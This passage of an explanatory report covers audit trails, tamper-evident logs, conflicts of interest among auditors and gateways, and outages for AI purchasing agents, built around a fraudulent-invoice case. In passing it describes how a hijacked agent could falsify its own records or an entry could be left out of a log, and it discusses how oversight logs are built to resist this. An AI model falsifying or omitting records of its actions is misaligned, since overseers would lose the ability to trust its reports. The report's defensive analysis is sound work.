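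## The case for trusting no single party

Under one proposal, the company deploying the AI would keep its own audit trail in an open format. Under a second, several outside parties would hold cryptographic fingerprints of that trail. The two proposals work best together. They would give auditors a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and outsiders would not have to trust any one supplier.

### Records the company keeps itself

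The company has to answer for the payment, whoever built the agent. Airia's *Why AI Accountability is Shifting from Vendors to Enterprises* (2026) argues that the deploying company chooses an AI system's data, instructions and safeguards, while model providers disclaim liability and often don't know what customers use their models for. Airia sells governance software to these companies. Its claim that accountability has permanently shifted to them goes too far, because the EU's AI Act also gives AI vendors duties. But the insurer and the regulator will probably question the company first, and it will need its own evidence to answer them.

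Some of that evidence exists nowhere else. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that people oversee their AI. Better proof would name the reviewer, specify what that person may decide and when they should step in, and record what happened when the system went wrong. In the invoice case, only the company knows which employee should have phoned the supplier and whether anyone did.

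An open format is useful because suppliers change. If the company keeps its records in OpenTelemetry, a free standard for describing what software does, an auditor can read them with its own tools and view entries from two vendors' agents side by side. But a shared format doesn't guarantee that the records contain the right facts, as Solozobov's pilot showed.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

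The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems. Under the Act, the provider is the firm that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the company that uses it. In the invoice case, the provider would be the application vendor. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 12* and *Article 26*, and the Council of the European Union's text of Article 19.

| Article | Who | Duty | How long |
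|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever builds the system | Make it able to record events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

Logs may need to be kept for more than six months, depending on the system's purpose, and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Authorities can ask a provider for its logs. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, so a regulator might be able to study a system's design long after its logs are gone.

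In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In the regulation, the EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation at national level. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

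Annex III does not list paying suppliers among its uses, so the company in the invoice case would probably have no duty under the Act to keep its agent's logs. Where the duty applies, it covers only logs "under their control", and a company that rents an agent may control only the logs its vendor hands over. The model provider, as a supplier to the application vendor, must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the vendor. The 2026 regulation adds fines for breaking that rule.

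Article 12 also doesn't mention tampering. A company could satisfy it with a file that any administrator can edit.

### Four payments in a tamper-evident log

An editable file is of little use to the company in a dispute with its insurer. The insurer might refuse to pay if the company's staff had switched off the bank-details rule, so it has reason to suspect any record that only the company has held. With a tamper-evident log, the insurer can check mathematically whether the record has been altered.

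Suppose the company logs four payments on the day of the fraud. Real logs typically use a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any record into a 256-bit number. This example uses a toy hash that a reader can check by hand. It multiplies the last three digits of the account number by 7, adds the amount in dollars, and keeps the last three digits of the result.

| Record | Account ending | Amount | Hash |
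|---|---|---|---|
| A | 214 | $500 | 998 |
| B | 377 | $820 | 459 |
| C | 662 | $9,000 | 634 |
| D | 905 | $175 | 510 |

Record C is the false invoice, and 662 is the criminal's account.

1. The company joins the hashes in pairs. To join two, it multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds them, and keeps the last three digits. A and B give 207, and C and D give 472.
2. It joins 207 and 472 in the same way and gets 925. This is the root, a single number that depends on all four records.
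3. It sends the root to outside witnesses, such as its insurer, its auditor and its bank. Each one stores 925 with the date.
4. Months later, the insurer asks for proof that record C was in the log that day. The company sends record C and two other numbers, 510 and 207. The insurer hashes C to get 634, joins it with 510 to get 472, and joins 207 with 472 to get 925, which matches the root it stored. It hasn't needed to see the other three payments.
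5. Now suppose an administrator had replaced the criminal's account in record C with the supplier's real one, ending in 418, to hide the missed check. Record C would hash to 926, C and D together would give 348, and the root would become 057. No witness has 057 on file.

The toy hash is easy to cheat. If the administrator also changed the amount to $8,708, record C would hash to 634 again and the root would return to 925. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

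The proof that a log includes a particular payment stays short as the log grows, because each doubling of the log adds only one number to the proof. For a log of a million payments, the proof is 20 numbers long.

### What the witnesses check

With only one witness, the company would need to corrupt just one outsider. It could also give the insurer one root and the regulator another, and each party's proofs would still work. Several witnesses who compare roots would expose the discrepancy. In modern public logs, witnesses also sign each new root before anyone relies on it. A witness signs only after checking that the new log contains the old one unchanged, with any new records added at the end.

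A public blockchain can do a similar job, because many independent computers keep copies of it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the audit trails of long-running agents this way.

The method has two limits. The administrator can edit freely until the company publishes the root, which leaves most of a day for tampering if it publishes daily and hardly any time if it publishes every minute. A witness also checks how the log has grown without reading the entries, so the insurer's software would sign 925 even with the payment to the criminal in it.

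### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

The web began using logs like this more than a decade ago, after a breach showed what happens without them. A firm called a certificate authority signs the certificate that a browser uses to recognise a genuine website. Any authority that a browser trusts can sign a certificate for any site, so one bad authority endangers everybody.

In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* lists 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names. DigiNotar revoked some of them without disclosing the breach. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the company admitted it only after someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, got a certificate warning and posted about it on a forum.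 By then about 300,000 internet addresses had checked the false Google certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran, the SANS Internet Storm Center reported. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, which went bankrupt that September.

The security firm Fox-IT investigated the DigiNotar breach for the Dutch interior ministry and published its final report, *Black Tulip*, in 2012. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* quotes its findings that DigiNotar had generally stored its logs on the same servers the intruder had taken over, and that there were signs of tampering. Investigators could still use suspicious entries as evidence, but they could not conclude from a lack of such entries that the intruder had done nothing.

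The response was Certificate Transparency, which Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes. Several independent organisations run public logs of certificates, and many browsers reject a certificate without proof that at least two logs have it. Authorities can still issue false certificates, but anyone can search the logs, so a website's owner can look for certificates it never asked for.

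Cloudflare's experience shows that people may not check the logs. The internet company runs some of them, as well as a service that warns customers about unauthorised certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for finding websites. Cloudflare's alerts didn't cover numeric addresses, and it hadn't turned them on for all its domains because its crude filters let through more alerts than staff could keep up with. Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, and Cloudflare mishandled two reports before acting on a third. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

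Nobody raised the alarm over Fina for about eighteen months, compared with about ten weeks for DigiNotar, which had no public log. But Cloudflare's team had a list of nine of the twelve certificates less than an hour and a half after seeing the report, and it could search the logs for others. Fox-IT never had such a complete record for DigiNotar. Cloudflare still calls the discovery lucky, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, and Fina could have kept these out of the logs.

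### Receipts from the services an agent calls

Most tools for monitoring AI agents collect their data from the agent or from whoever runs it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that a hijacked agent can falsify its own records and a dishonest operator can rewrite them. Figuera proposes Sello, a system in which the service the agent calls signs a receipt for what it received. Sello is modeled on Apple's AirTag, which can't connect to the internet itself and relies on passing iPhones to report its location in messages that only the AirTag's owner can read.

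Applied to the false invoice, with the company as the agent's owner, Sello would work like this.

1. The company gives its agent a signed access token that contains the company's public encryption key.
2. The agent presents the token to the bank with the payment order. It can't substitute another key without breaking the token's signature.
3. The bank writes a receipt containing the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the order and the reply. It encrypts the receipt so that only the company can read it, then signs it.
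4. The bank publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log with outside witnesses.
5. The company finds the receipt through a reference derived from the token, checks the bank's signature and decrypts the contents.

The receipt holds only a hash of the order, so the company still has to keep the order itself. If the company's copy produces the same hash, nobody has changed the payee since the bank received the order. Checking the order therefore requires both the company's archive and the shared log.

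A thief with the bank's signing key could produce false receipts, much as DigiNotar's intruder produced false certificates. Sello checks whether the key was still valid when the log received the receipt, so the thief can't backdate a receipt to before the theft.

Figuera compares Sello with other projects from 2025 and 2026, five of which appear below. The comparison supports Figuera's own design, but it is a useful guide to which party one must trust to accept each record.

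| System | Who signs the record | Public log |
|---|---|---|
| Signet | The agent's side and the tool server | None |
| AgentROA | A gateway under the operator's control | Intended |
| Attested Intelligence | A proxy under the operator's control | None; recipients get evidence files directly |
| ScopeBlind's draft standard | Whoever runs the proxy between agent and tool | None |
| Agent Passport System | The agent that acts | Not part of Figuera's description |
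| Sello | The service the agent calls | Yes, with witnesses |

*NovaFabric* (2026) aims to let an investigator replay an agent's run as well as check the evidence for tampering. Replay might help explain why the agent approved the invoice, which the bank's receipt can't do.

### Entries that were false or missing from the start

Witnesses can't tell whether an entry was true when the company wrote it. If the company's software recorded a phone call to the supplier before every payment, even when no one had called, the log would preserve the false entries unchanged. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept witnessed roots as protection against later changes, but require attested hardware to guard against fabrication before an entry is logged.

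It would still make lying harder, because the company has to commit to its record of events before it knows which payments will go wrong. An administrator who hears about the fraud a month later is too late to add a phone call to that record.

Leaving an entry out is easier. If the application never logged record C, the root would cover the other three payments and every proof would work. Somebody would find the gap only by comparing the log with another party's records, such as a bank statement or a signed receipt from the bank showing $9,000 going to account 662. Figuera concedes that an agent can avoid a receipt by not calling the service, but an agent can't pay a criminal without some service moving the money. The weakness matters more for steps that leave no trace when skipped, such as looking up the supplier's account number.

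Collusion is harder to guard against. Sello can't expose a fabrication if every service the agent calls takes part in it, so its protection improves as the agent deals with more independent services.

A stronger remedy for missing entries would be for the payment system to reject any order without proof of inclusion in the log, just as browsers reject unlogged certificates. The company could switch off that rule in its own payment system, so the check would be more convincing if the bank performed it.

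Ghanem and Al-Bander would also attach a statement of scope to each important record, saying whether the observation finished, which set of events it came from, and what it excludes and why. A company could lie in that statement too. But if it declared in March that its log covered only payments above $1,000, it couldn't tell the insurer in June that the log was complete.

### Secrets, costs and someone to read the log

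Certificate Transparency works partly because certificates are public, so Google can search the logs for certificates issued in its name. The supplier in the invoice case would be best placed to notice that account 662 isn't its own, but no company will publish its payments for suppliers to search. If a company publishes only roots, outsiders can check only that nobody has changed the records. Sello's encrypted receipts have the same drawback, because only the agent's owner can read them.

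If the owner loses the encryption key, they can no longer read any past receipts, and anyone who steals it can read every receipt in the public log. Plain hashes can also reveal data, because someone who knew the company's suppliers could hash likely payments until one matched the hash of record D. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. It also helps the company comply with privacy law, which may require it to delete personal data from a log that is supposed to keep everything. If the shared log contains only hashes, the company can delete a record and its random number, and the remaining hash reveals nothing useful.

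Publishing a 32-byte root every hour would take less than 300 kilobytes of storage a year. The full records would take more space, and Sello adds a public entry for every call the agent makes. Reviewing the records is probably the larger burden, as Cloudflare found when it couldn't review its alerts by hand. Software could compare the bank's receipts with the company's log every night and report mismatches to the insurer, which has a reason to read them because it pays when the checks fail.

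The bank has less reason to take part. Figuera admits that services currently gain nothing by issuing receipts. Browser makers could push certificate authorities into logging by rejecting unlogged certificates, but no one has similar power over every bank and software firm an agent might call. A large company could demand receipts in its contracts, while a small one can at least keep its own log and send the root to its insurer every day.

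## Conflicts of interest when someone pays or owns the checker

The firms most willing to pay for a check usually hope for a good result, so every candidate to provide the trust layer has some reason to report favourably.

The application vendor has the most direct conflict. If its logs show that its software left the earlier payment out of the prompt, the vendor may owe the company compensation. A model provider has the same reason to avoid finding fault with its model.

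Cloud providers sell their own models and own parts of the firms whose models they host. Microsoft put its share of OpenAI's for-profit company at about 27% in October 2025, worth roughly $135 billion. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings reported in March 2025. Both developers have raised more money since, so these holdings will have changed. The stakes probably have little effect on how a provider logs one customer's invoice, but they matter more when it decides how prominently to report that a model from a company it partly owns has been failing.

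An independent gateway vendor earns its fees whichever model a customer picks, but it evaluates its own filters, and its owners can sell the company. Chip makers have a conflict of interest over what evidence people should demand. If regulators required attestation for every agent that makes payments, companies would have to rent servers with chips that support it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA therefore have a commercial reason to recommend such a rule even where a cheaper log would be enough.

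An auditor has a conflict of interest when the vendor chooses it, pays it and can replace it the next year, even though none of the auditor's own products is involved in the invoice case. Economists have studied this conflict more closely than the others, and one group ran an experiment on it.

### Who paid the auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

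Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost an estimated 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new auditing system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes.

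1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

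Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some factories under the old system without warning their auditors. These checks showed how often ordinary audits were false.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for smoke particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
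| Back-check readings for smoke particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for smoke particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. A made-up figure just under the limit cost nothing to produce and was unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them, since auditors still placed far more factories just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the engineers did.

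Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. So the improvement can't have come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

Factories under the new system also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others about six months after the last audits. The size of this effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

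The dirtiest factories made nearly all the pollution cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against factories that exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against those just over the limit.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise when it started. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks could skip the work or accept a bribe, and a factory that could choose its auditor would still look for a lenient one.

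### How far the result carries over to software

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but they believe the conflict of interest exists wherever the audited party hires the auditor. They cite research that found a similar pattern in credit ratings by comparing an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

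Back-checks should work well for software if the evidence is kept. A second auditor could pull the same 25 payments from the same log, or send the purchasing agent the same doctored invoices, and compare its findings with the first auditor's. The vendor would have to keep the tested version available, because an update might otherwise cause the two audits to differ. The auditors would also have to compare failure rates instead of single answers.

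Back-checks are also likely to catch an auditor who falsifies many reports. If a second auditor repeats one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies a single report has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance. If each repeat costs as much as the original, the back-checks add 20% to the audit bill.

Other parts of the Gujarat scheme are harder to copy. Its auditors measured smoke particles against a legal limit in milligrams, while a SOC 2 auditor judges whether a control was suitable, and two honest auditors can disagree about that. A court order also required Gujarat's factories to submit audits, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. Most software audits are voluntary, so a vendor that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the scheme and buy an ordinary report unless its customers insisted on the stricter kind.

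An auditor also needs time to learn how a software company works. Financial auditors have the same problem, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that their assignments might last longer than a year. An auditor that stays longer learns more but also grows closer to the client. However, the client has less power over an auditor it can't dismiss.

### Delve and its customers' certificates

The price of an audit was also a warning sign at Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies collect evidence for SOC 2 reports and other certificates. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023. Investors valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

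In March 2026 an anonymous Delve customer, writing as DeepDelver, accused the company of faking compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and records of security exercises nobody had run. Delve then allegedly drafted the auditors' conclusions itself and sent the reports to audit firms that signed them without proper testing. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers had used one of two audit firms in the previous six months.

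DeepDelver also describes negotiating the price of a SOC 2 report down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate and a 200-hour security test included. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the security test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. As in Gujarat, the fee looks too low to cover the work.

Much of the evidence comes from a spreadsheet of customers' reports that DeepDelver says Delve exposed online. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical mistakes, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. The auditor's conclusion was the same in all 259 Type 2 reports, with the same word missing. These similarities are weaker proof than they seem, since auditors normally use standard wording and a shared template would copy its mistakes into every report. The more serious allegation,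 which a shared template would not excuse, is that somebody wrote the conclusions before the period under review had ended.

Delve denies the accusations. It says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors give the final opinions, that customers can choose their own auditors, and that the allegedly fake evidence consisted of templates. But Kaushik apologised to customers, writing that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. The company said it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and offering customers free new audits. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it, The Tech reported.

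One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, the gateway that Kong compares with its own product. LiteLLM obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 security certificate through Delve and displayed both to its users. After attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM's software in March 2026, two people sued Delve, Mercor (a recruiting company that used LiteLLM) and LiteLLM's owner. According to compliancehub.wiki, their complaint, in a federal court in Texas, accuses Delve of fabricating at least 494 compliance reports. Law360's *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)* dates the case to 5 April 2026. The claims were unproven when compliancehub.wiki described them that month.

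LiteLLM has since left Delve and said it would seek new certificates through a competitor. The complaint treats this as an implicit admission that the old ones were inadequate. But a company would probably leave a supplier facing such accusations even if its own audit had been sound.

The affair adds a conflict that Gujarat's factories didn't have. An auditor who displeases a platform that refers 100 clients could lose all of them, whereas failing one software company risks only that company's business. Even a customer who chooses freely from the platform's list could therefore get an auditor that depends on the platform. IANS advises buyers to ask whether an audit firm has a business relationship with the platform and whether the auditor designed its own tests.

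Customers had reasons not to question their audits. DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. The company wanted the report to win business, and a stricter auditor would have slowed that down. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that at least one listed company advertised its SOC 2 status in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) based on a Delve report. Its investors had more reason to object than the company did, but they had no part in choosing the auditor.

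### AIUC as standard-setter, tester and insurer

AIUC combines more roles than Delve, and does so openly. It tests and certifies agents against its own standard, accredits the auditors, and sells the insurance. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A strict standard might drive away customers, and an auditor that complained about a lax one would be criticising its own accreditor.

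The same review compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which charged the companies whose debt they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly, because AIUC loses money if the agents it certifies cause losses. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which had no such liability.

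How much insurance helps depends on the amounts involved. Suppose a vendor pays AIUC $60,000 a year in fees and premiums, and the policy would pay $1 million if the agent sent a large payment to a criminal. If a careless agent had a 3% chance of doing so each year, AIUC would expect to pay out $30,000 and keep the other $30,000, before its own costs. On the same basis, it would expect to lose money only if the chance rose above 6%. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a strong reason to reject terrible agents but a much weaker one to reject mediocre ones.

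If the vendor takes the certificate without the insurance, AIUC has no claims to pay. If AIUC passes some of the risk to other insurers, its own losses shrink. AIUC could also charge a higher premium for a riskier agent and certify it anyway, and the vendor's customers would see only the certificate. An insurer can also misjudge risk, as AIG did when it guaranteed so much mortgage debt that it needed a government rescue in 2008.

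A finance director should therefore ask whether AIUC has insured this agent, for how much, and who would pay a claim. A policy with a high coverage limit for payment errors would be better evidence of AIUC's confidence than the certificate. AIUC could make its case more convincing by publishing how many agents fail its tests and how often certified agents lead to claims.

AIUC also has close ties to some of the firms it certifies. In August, KPMG (2026) announced the certificate for its aIQ Capture agent and reported that the agent had undergone more than 900 technical tests. KPMG also said it would join the consortium of more than 250 members that helps shape AIUC's standards. AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship".

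KPMG became AIUC's customer, an adviser on its rules and perhaps a future business partner in the same week. Nothing in the announcement suggests that AIUC tested the agent leniently, and large accounting firms know a lot about writing audit standards. But if KPMG's agent had failed, AIUC would have disappointed a firm whose support could help the standard succeed. A body that neither sells certificates nor hopes to work with KPMG would be better placed to judge the result, but AIUC-1 has no equivalent of the accreditation bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001.

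### Portkey after its sale

Portkey, a specialist firm, provided a gateway to more than 3,000 models and tools through one interface. Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced on 30 April 2026 that it would buy Portkey. It completed the purchase 29 days later, which gave customers little time to move before the owner changed.

Palo Alto Networks promised to keep supporting existing and new Portkey customers. It also made Portkey the central gateway of Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform, and said it would integrate the gateway with its products for identifying agents and monitoring their performance.

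Portkey may stay neutral between model providers, since its new owner, Palo Alto Networks, makes its money from security products. Its neutrality between security products is less certain. Palo Alto Networks could keep Portkey working with a rival's content filter, but give new features only to customers who buy its own filter, without breaking the promise of support.

If Palo Alto Networks' filter lets the doctored invoice through, the same company now also keeps the log of what the filter received. Before the sale, a gateway firm with no stake in the filter would have kept that log. This is a reason to doubt the arrangement, but it isn't evidence of bias. The sale also gave Portkey the backing of a much larger security company.

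Because a customer can't stop a supplier's owners from selling, its contract could let it leave without penalty if the owner changes and require the supplier to hand over the gateway's logs in an open format. A company that sends the root of its log to outside witnesses every day could also show that the new owner hadn't rewritten the old records.

### Remedies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American accounting faced the same problem after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the investigation advanced, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

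Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audit and required the partners in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It also created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. Independent members of the client's board, instead of its managers, became responsible for hiring the auditor and setting its fee, but the client still paid for the audit. A decade later, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

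**Bans on consulting** address the part of Andersen's income that was easiest to separate from auditing. In AI, such a ban would stop a firm from designing a vendor's payment rule and then certifying it. It would not have covered everything DeepDelver alleges, because Delve was never the auditor. A rule for software audits would also have to cover platforms that prepare the evidence and then introduce the client to an auditor.

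**Rotation** has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. During the debate on the act, three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress required only a change of audit partner. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and dropped it after companies and the House of Representatives opposed it. The European Union requires listed companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years. Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years, but its auditors still filed many false reports. A factory that had to replace one lenient auditor could hire another. Rotation is likely to work better when someone other than the client picks the next auditor.

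**Public inspection** resembles the back-checks in Gujarat. The PCAOB found that auditors had signed without enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate the problem across all audits, but two decades of inspection still haven't made sound audits routine.

Inspection also depends on audit firms not knowing in advance which audits will be checked. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC, partly because its staff had used leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired were involved in the leak. The leak is a good argument for the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues want for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and that period should cover inspectors as well. The PCAOB's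 inspections cover audits of listed companies and brokers, not SOC 2 reports, so a SOC 2 report on a purchasing agent relies on accountants reviewing one another's work.

Nobody can measure the act's effect precisely, because Congress applied it to listed companies generally rather than to a randomly chosen half. **A separate payer** therefore has the best evidence behind it, even though the experiment in Gujarat tested it only alongside random assignment and back-checks. Finance has had a weaker version since 2008, when New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge their fees upfront. An agency could then be paid even if the client disliked the rating, but the client still chose the agency.

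A group of large buyers could run the full version for AI agents. Each vendor would pay a set fee into a common fund, which would pick auditors at random, pay them, and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. Vendors would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't use the fee to influence the results. The buyers would have to refuse ordinary audit reports, or vendors would avoid the scheme.

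An insurer could pay for the audits instead, but it would also have a conflict of interest. Before selling a policy, it wants to assess the risk accurately. After a claim over a false invoice, it saves money if the auditor finds that the company's payment checks were switched off. The insurer and the company should therefore agree on an auditor when the policy is sold, before either knows which finding would help it.

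## Bottlenecks from outages, breaches and scarce auditors

A gateway run by an honest operator can still fail. When it does, the purchasing agent stops working even if every model is available. A thief who breaks into the gateway may also find the keys to all the models.

### Hours lost in a year

Suppose a model provider's service works 99.7% of the time. An agent that depends on it loses 0.3% of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 26 hours. If the company adds a gateway that works 99.9% of the time, the agent needs both to work, so its availability falls to 0.997 × 0.999, or about 99.6%, and it loses about 35 hours a year.

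The gateway can make up for this by switching to a second provider when the first fails. If each provider works 99.7% of the time and they fail independently, both are down at once for about five minutes a year (0.003 × 0.003 of the year). The agent is then down for about 9 hours a year, nearly all because of the gateway's own failures.

Switching providers helps less if both rent servers from the same cloud. If that cloud is down 0.1% of the time, and this accounts for about a third of each provider's downtime, switching doesn't help during that third.

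| Arrangement | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|
| One provider, called directly | 26 |
| One provider behind a gateway | 35 |
| Two independent providers behind a gateway | 9 |
| Two providers in one cloud, with the gateway elsewhere | 18 |
| Two providers and the gateway, all in one cloud | 9 |

The last row assumes that only cloud outages stop the gateway. This arrangement looks as good as having independent providers because the gateway and the models fail during the same hours. But a cloud outage also stops anything else the company keeps in that cloud, perhaps including the log.

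A second copy of the gateway could cut the 9 hours to minutes, but only if the two copies don't fail for the same reason. *The AI Gateway Is the SPOF Nobody Named*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co about single points of failure, recommends running copies in several regions and managing their settings separately. If the copies shared settings, one bad change could break them all at once.

Providers' uptime is harder to measure than these round numbers suggest. The same essay reports that Anthropic's customers had 184.5 hours of disruption in one December. That is about a quarter of the month, so the figure probably includes hours when only some customers or features were affected. A company would learn more about uptime by timing its own requests.

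### Two outages in the autumn of 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, at its data centres in northern Virginia. InfoQ (2025) attributes this to a hidden defect in the software that manages the service's network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the event from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day, about fourteen and a half hours. DynamoDB's error rates were elevated for less than three of those hours, but the equipment that spreads traffic between servers had connection errors for more than eight and a half.

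The failure affected more than 75 Amazon services, according to Converge Digest. They included SageMaker, which companies use to build and run AI models, and CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log. Anyone investigating what an agent did that morning might therefore have found late or missing entries. The AI search service Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a failure in the same region four years earlier also began with address errors and took many other companies' services offline.

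Cloudflare also had an outage on 18 November. About 20% of the world's websites use its network, which carries traffic between them and their visitors. According to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring firm, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots, and the software that routes traffic crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, and Cloudflare restored everything by 17:06. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and OpenAI's video app Sora among the services affected, and adds that Claude reportedly had problems too.

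OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have separate models, so a company might reasonably choose one as a backup for the other. If their outages were independent, two providers with 99.7% uptime would be down together for about five minutes a year. If ChatGPT and Claude were both unavailable for three hours that day, that equals nearly forty years of expected joint downtime. The independence assumption therefore looks much too generous, even though the reports concern the chat applications and an agent's calls may have taken a different route.

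A company that wants a real backup has to find out which cloud and which network each provider depends on. For example, a second route to Claude through Amazon's cloud would probably have survived Cloudflare's failure in November, but not necessarily Amazon's in October.

A customer also has to be able to switch providers during an outage. According to Converge Digest, most Cloudflare customers couldn't get into their control panel during the outage, because signing in relied on a Cloudflare bot check that had also failed. They couldn't easily redirect their traffic until Cloudflare recovered. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

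### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway stores a key for every model provider it calls, and perhaps for tools as well. Without a gateway, a dozen applications would each store their own keys, so a thief would have more places to attack but would find fewer keys in each.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of the LiteLLM gateway to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. Both versions contained code that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM had been running to check its own code. Attackers had corrupted Trivy and used it to obtain a token that let them publish software under LiteLLM's name. LiteLLM was displaying security certificates at the time of the attack.

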